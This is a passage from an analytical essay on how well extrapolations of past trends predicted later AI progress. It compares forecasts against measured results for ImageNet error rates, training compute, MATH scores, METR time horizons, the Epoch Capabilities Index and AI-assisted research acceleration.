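The old rate came closer in three cases out of four, but four cases are too few to show how often it would do so in general. Even if the four were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. The five-year and ten-year results don't add much, because both come from the same technology and the same starting point.

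The four cases aren't a random sample either. They have unusually good records and famous breaks, so the selection effect that exaggerates early gains biases the comparison towards the old rate. AI Impacts' larger collection has a similar bias, and Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts don't test the years after a jump separately.

The two-year rule also affects the score. It counts the early burst as part of the starting level, so forecasts based on the old rate start from progress they would not have predicted. This greatly improved the old rate's score for sequencing. A one-year rule, or one that waited for the next record, would change several of the numbers, and changing the rule in this way has already been shown to reverse the result for aircraft.

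Counting winners also leaves out the size of the errors. For disks in 2009, the old rate of 55 percent and the recent rate of 39 percent both gave very bad forecasts, but the recent rate would have counted as the winner. For aircraft, the winning forecast was still nearly 500 miles per hour too low after ten years.

To estimate a success rate, someone would have to define a break, collect every technology that meets the definition, and fix the forecasting date before looking at what followed. If the old rate really does come closer three times out of four, distinguishing that reliably from chance would take about thirty independent cases.

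## Which part of the AI record has predicted later systems best?

Artificial intelligence adds several cases, and in some of them forecasters published their numbers before the result. These cases can't provide the thirty independent cases needed to estimate a success rate, because most of them involve the same methods and the same few companies. But AI researchers measure progress often, so a forecaster can compare forecasts based on a long record, a recent stretch and a single jump within one technology.

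### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs labelled photographs, with five guesses for each. The best program got 28.2 percent of the images wrong in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, got 16.4 percent wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the earlier trend if progress is measured in percentage points, four years on a logarithmic scale, and six years using the reciprocal of the error rate. The contest had run only twice before, so the data can't show which scale is right.

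Here are some forecasts that start from AlexNet's score. The old rate is the change from 2010 to 2011.

| What the forecaster extends | Error in 2015 (percent) | Error in 2017 (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old rate, 2.4 points a year | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Old rate, 8.5 percent a year | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| AlexNet's gain repeated, 36 percent a year | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Actual | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Assuming the jump would repeat gave the best forecast for 2015 by a wide margin, which is unusual among the cases so far. This worked only when the jump was treated as a percentage cut in errors, since repeating AlexNet's gain of 9.4 percentage points each year would have removed every error by 2014. A forecaster in 2012 had reason to expect more large gains because nothing obvious stopped researchers from building deeper networks on faster chips, and the 2015 winner had 152 layers. According to AI Impacts' *Time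 for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and then only three more to match a trained one.

### Training compute

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated the growth of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, starting with AlexNet in 2012. It found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since then, or grown about 11-fold a year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew about fivefold a year.

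If compute grew fivefold a year for the five years after OpenAI's estimate, it grew about 3,100-fold in total. Extrapolating OpenAI's rate would have given about 200,000-fold, which is 64 times too high. Extrapolating the rate from before 2012 would have given less than sixfold, which is about 550 times too low. On that assumption, OpenAI's rate was more accurate than the older one, but still a poor guide.

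Part of the problem was that OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually expensive system that used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Those two systems alone, five years apart, imply growth of about 12-fold a year, so the estimate depended heavily on one exceptional project.

A simple budget calculation would have shown that the rate was unsustainable. Even if a dollar bought 40 percent more computing each year, 11.5-fold annual growth in computing would require spending to rise about eightfold a year. A training run that cost $1 million would cost about $37 billion five years later. At fivefold annual growth, it would cost about $580 million, which a large company can pay.

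### The MATH forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, sponsored a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on several AI tests. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. The forecasters' central predictions were 12.7 percent by June 2022, 21 percent by 2023, 31 percent by 2024 and 52 percent by 2025.

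Steinhardt wrote in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021) that he found the 2025 figure surprisingly high and wondered how the forecasters had reached it. Their numbers rise by about 60 percent a year after the first year, so they already expected the score to gain many more points per year later on. In June 2022 Google's model Minerva solved 50.3 percent, reaching the level forecast for 2025 about three years early.

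*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, made a far more pessimistic extrapolation. It tested models of different sizes and calculated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reach 40 percent on MATH. Minerva passed 50 percent with 540 billion parameters, or 5.4 × 10^11.

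Their curve described the effect of enlarging a model and changing nothing else. Google also trained Minerva on a large collection of mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning before answering, and took the most common answer from many attempts. A forecaster could have known about some of these methods in 2021, but fitting the size curve more carefully would not have accounted for them.

Extrapolating from Minerva's jump would also have overshot, though less badly. The odds of a correct answer had risen about 14-fold in a year. Another rise of that size would have meant a score of 93 percent by mid-2023, but models didn't score that high until 2024.

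### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores with a ceiling make long forecasts awkward, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a measure without one. The paper comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its measure, a model's 50 percent time horizon, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR thinks length is informative because AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

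METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve that relates success to task length. That curve amounts to

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*k*

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the odds are 4 to 1, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*). If *k* is 1, it is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, and if *k* is 0.5, a sixteenth.

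The curve hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by METR's original method. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Testing the time-horizon trend

METR's 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. A forecaster reading it could have used either the seven-month pace or a faster one. The table compares the forecast from each pace with the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026.

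| Starting point | Forecast at 207 days a doubling | Forecast at four months a doubling | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (60 minutes) | 190 minutes | 430 minutes | 719 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (214 minutes) | 390 minutes | 600 minutes | 719 minutes |

The faster pace gave more accurate forecasts from both starting points, but it was still too slow. The horizon doubled about every 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6.

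The 719 figure is much less precise than it looks. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes correcting a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The correction lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Lowering the whole interval in proportion puts its bottom end at about 5 hours. The old rate's forecast of a little over 3 hours is below that, while the faster rate's forecast of about 7 hours is well inside the interval. So the result counts against the seven-month trend but can't show that progress was faster than a doubling every four months.

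Changes in method have also changed the estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) added tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of 33 models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 137 minutes to 214 although the model had not changed, an increase equal to more than four months of progress at the old rate. A forecaster who compared an old estimate of one model with a new estimate of the next would have mistaken the revision for progress.

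The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length does. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could cause the second kind of error.

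A more awkward problem is that the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024, just when the trend appeared to speed up. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, and a year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes.

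This could explain a burst in 2024, but progress should have slowed once models reached the harder part of the scale. Instead, the horizon kept doubling at nearly the same rate, about every 91 days between those two Claude models and about every 97 days over the following year. If anything, Fithian's result makes the second year's progress more impressive, because it came on the harder part of the scale.

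In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next large model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. The estimate puts Mythos far above the old trend, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a three-month doubling time from a four-month one. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

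### People who forecast from the same chart

Some researchers expected much faster progress than the four-month trend, and were wrong for a while. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonable arguments that models might reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 through much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks whose results a computer can check). GPT-5 managed a little over two hours, and the 8-hour horizon arrived about six months late. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress had sped up somewhat but not greatly. Extending the 135-day pace from GPT-5 gives about 545 minutes for Opus 4.6, a respectable forecast.

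Cautious forecasts for 2026 did no better, although the optimists' misses in 2025 had given people good reason for caution. A researcher who now works at METR published forecasts for the year on January 14. A month later, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the ones about software already felt "much too conservative".

### The Epoch index and cyber tasks

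The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a cleaner test because Epoch AI estimated the new rate of progress before later scores were known. The index combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, so models can be compared even if they were not all run on the same benchmarks. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before.

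The best score in December 2025 was 154.7. At the recent rate of 15 points a year, the best score would have reached about 166 by September 2026, and at the earlier rate about 160. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, about one point above the first projection and seven above the second.

This test slightly favors the faster rate because the best score stays flat between releases and rises when a strong model comes out. A forecaster who checks on the day of a record therefore sees the frontier at its highest point relative to the trend. This timing is unlikely to account for seven points, though it could easily account for one or two. OpenAI's version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which compares this with Epoch's more recent estimate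 of 14.

The index and the time horizon probably record the same break in trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the index goes with a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, the index's earlier pace of eight points a year corresponds to a doubling every seven and a half months, and its later pace of fifteen points a year to one every four months. These almost exactly match the two paces in METR's data. The agreement makes the measurements more credible, but it isn't evidence that two separate technologies sped up.

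Forecasts for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, have repeatedly been too low. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. It later shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) then reported that newer models were above both trends, so even someone who switched to the faster rate as soon as it was available would have forecast too little progress.

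### Did other kinds of task make good analogies?

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the time-horizon method to other tests. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming puzzles were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar pace. The horizon for self-driving cars was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

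A forecaster in August 2025 could have applied these rates to software tasks. Starting from GPT-5, doubling every six months gives about 430 minutes by February 2026, and doubling every two months gives about 1,700. The measured value was 719 minutes, which falls inside that range. Doubling every four months, the middle of the range, gives 600 minutes, a better forecast than the 390 from the long software record. The self-driving rate would have given about 260 minutes, the worst of these forecasts.

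The useful analogies were with tasks that improved for the same reason as software. A few companies train general models that do all these tasks, so a better training method raises many scores at once, much as a recession affects neighbouring school districts. Half a dozen tests therefore provide far less evidence about what the companies will do next than the same number of independent tests would.

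Even among computer tasks, not all measures show the same trend. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. It found no clear acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML, which doesn't let models use outside tools. Epoch notes that it had only about a year of older WeirdML data, too little to detect a change reliably.

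Forecasters also can't infer the level of performance from a borrowed rate of improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' real tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

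These figures allow a rough estimate of the horizon on real work. Taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, the equation for the odds gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *k* | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On real work, the 50 percent horizon grew nearly as fast as it did on benchmarks, but from a far lower level. The 80 percent horizon barely moved, because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Both 80 percent figures lie well outside the range of tasks used to estimate them, so they need confirmation. The second 80 percent figure happens to match Naam's own estimate for OpenAI, which is 16 minutes when adjusted for impossible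 tasks and faulty tools. Naam puts Google's figure at about nine minutes.

Naam argues from such data that the famous charts mislead people about the real world. By his calculation, converting index scores into task lengths gives horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal record and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap has been growing. He is right that the gap is large, and on the 80 percent measure he seems right that it has been growing. But on growth, the same company's data give a different answer at 50 percent, so a forecaster has to say which level of reliability matters for the job. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

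Work that needs judgement may belong to a different class. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR extended the time-horizon tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on checkable tasks. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single round of results can't show how fast models are improving at these tasks, so nobody can yet say whether judgement is following the same path some years behind.

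The choice of scale matters here, as it did with stones and Elo in Go. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so an apparent acceleration may come from the scale itself. That objection is strong when someone turns a score into a date for some event in the world, but weaker when a forecaster only wants to predict the next score on the same scale, as in the tests against Opus 4.6 and Astra. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* similarly argues that a line that has been straight for years often stays straight for another year or two, but that nobody knows what a given height on it will mean in practice.

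### Is the faster rate here to stay?

The best argument that the break will last is that the faster rate has kept predicting new models and that AI now helps to build AI. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 examining the second claim. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance probably accounts for most of the present acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not. It saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress within a year, though it said its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

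Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. METR's judgement deserves weight because it saw the evidence, but outsiders can't tell how much the conclusion depends on one reading of it.

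Anthropic's public models alone don't settle whether its progress jumped or changed pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that they could fit a single step up with Mythos and the same rate before and after. He says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they keep climbing after the step. But there are only a few unreleased models, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of them share dates with public models and takes them to be versions of the same underlying systems. If so, those two add little independent evidence about speed. dprkay's preferred fit has both a jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards that is 1.63 times the earlier one.

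dprkay's post gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the break. Treating that as the old rate throughout, the competing readings lead to these gains:

| Reading of Anthropic's record | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A level shift, then the old rate | 15 points | 46 points |
| A jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep | 25 points | 75 points |
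| A rate 1.9 times as fast | 29 points | 87 points |
| The top of METR's interval, 2.8 times | 43 points | 128 points |

Another year of results should separate the first reading from the others. The second and third differ by only four points a year, so one unusually good or bad model could hide the difference. Small changes to the baseline matter just as much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 points a year, the new one is only about 1.45 times as fast. If analysts chose October 2025 as the break date because scores began rising faster then, that choice would also make the speedup look larger than it is.

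Growth in spending could also produce a temporary period of fast progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training compute only if other inputs, such as staff or experiments, contributed most of the effect.

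*METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and the essay attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which started as a tiny part of training. If reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 50 percent of all training compute in two years, while the total grows fivefold a year, its compute grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, and then its compute can grow no faster than the total. The essay forecast that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027. The index showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026.

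nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, uses OpenAI as an analogous case for Anthropic. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate roughly doubled too. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry's best score did not speed up twice. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change should not be the same one, arriving later. Nobody credited OpenAI's to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to help much.

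This is a close analogy by the field's standards, since the two companies build similar products with similar methods. Its obvious weakness is that agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so the same doubling could have a different cause the second time. OpenAI's scores rose along a roughly straight line after its break, so by analogy Anthropic's index should continue at its new pace and gain about 29 points in the year to October 2027. The gain should be larger if AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, and smaller if reinforcement learning has no room left to grow.
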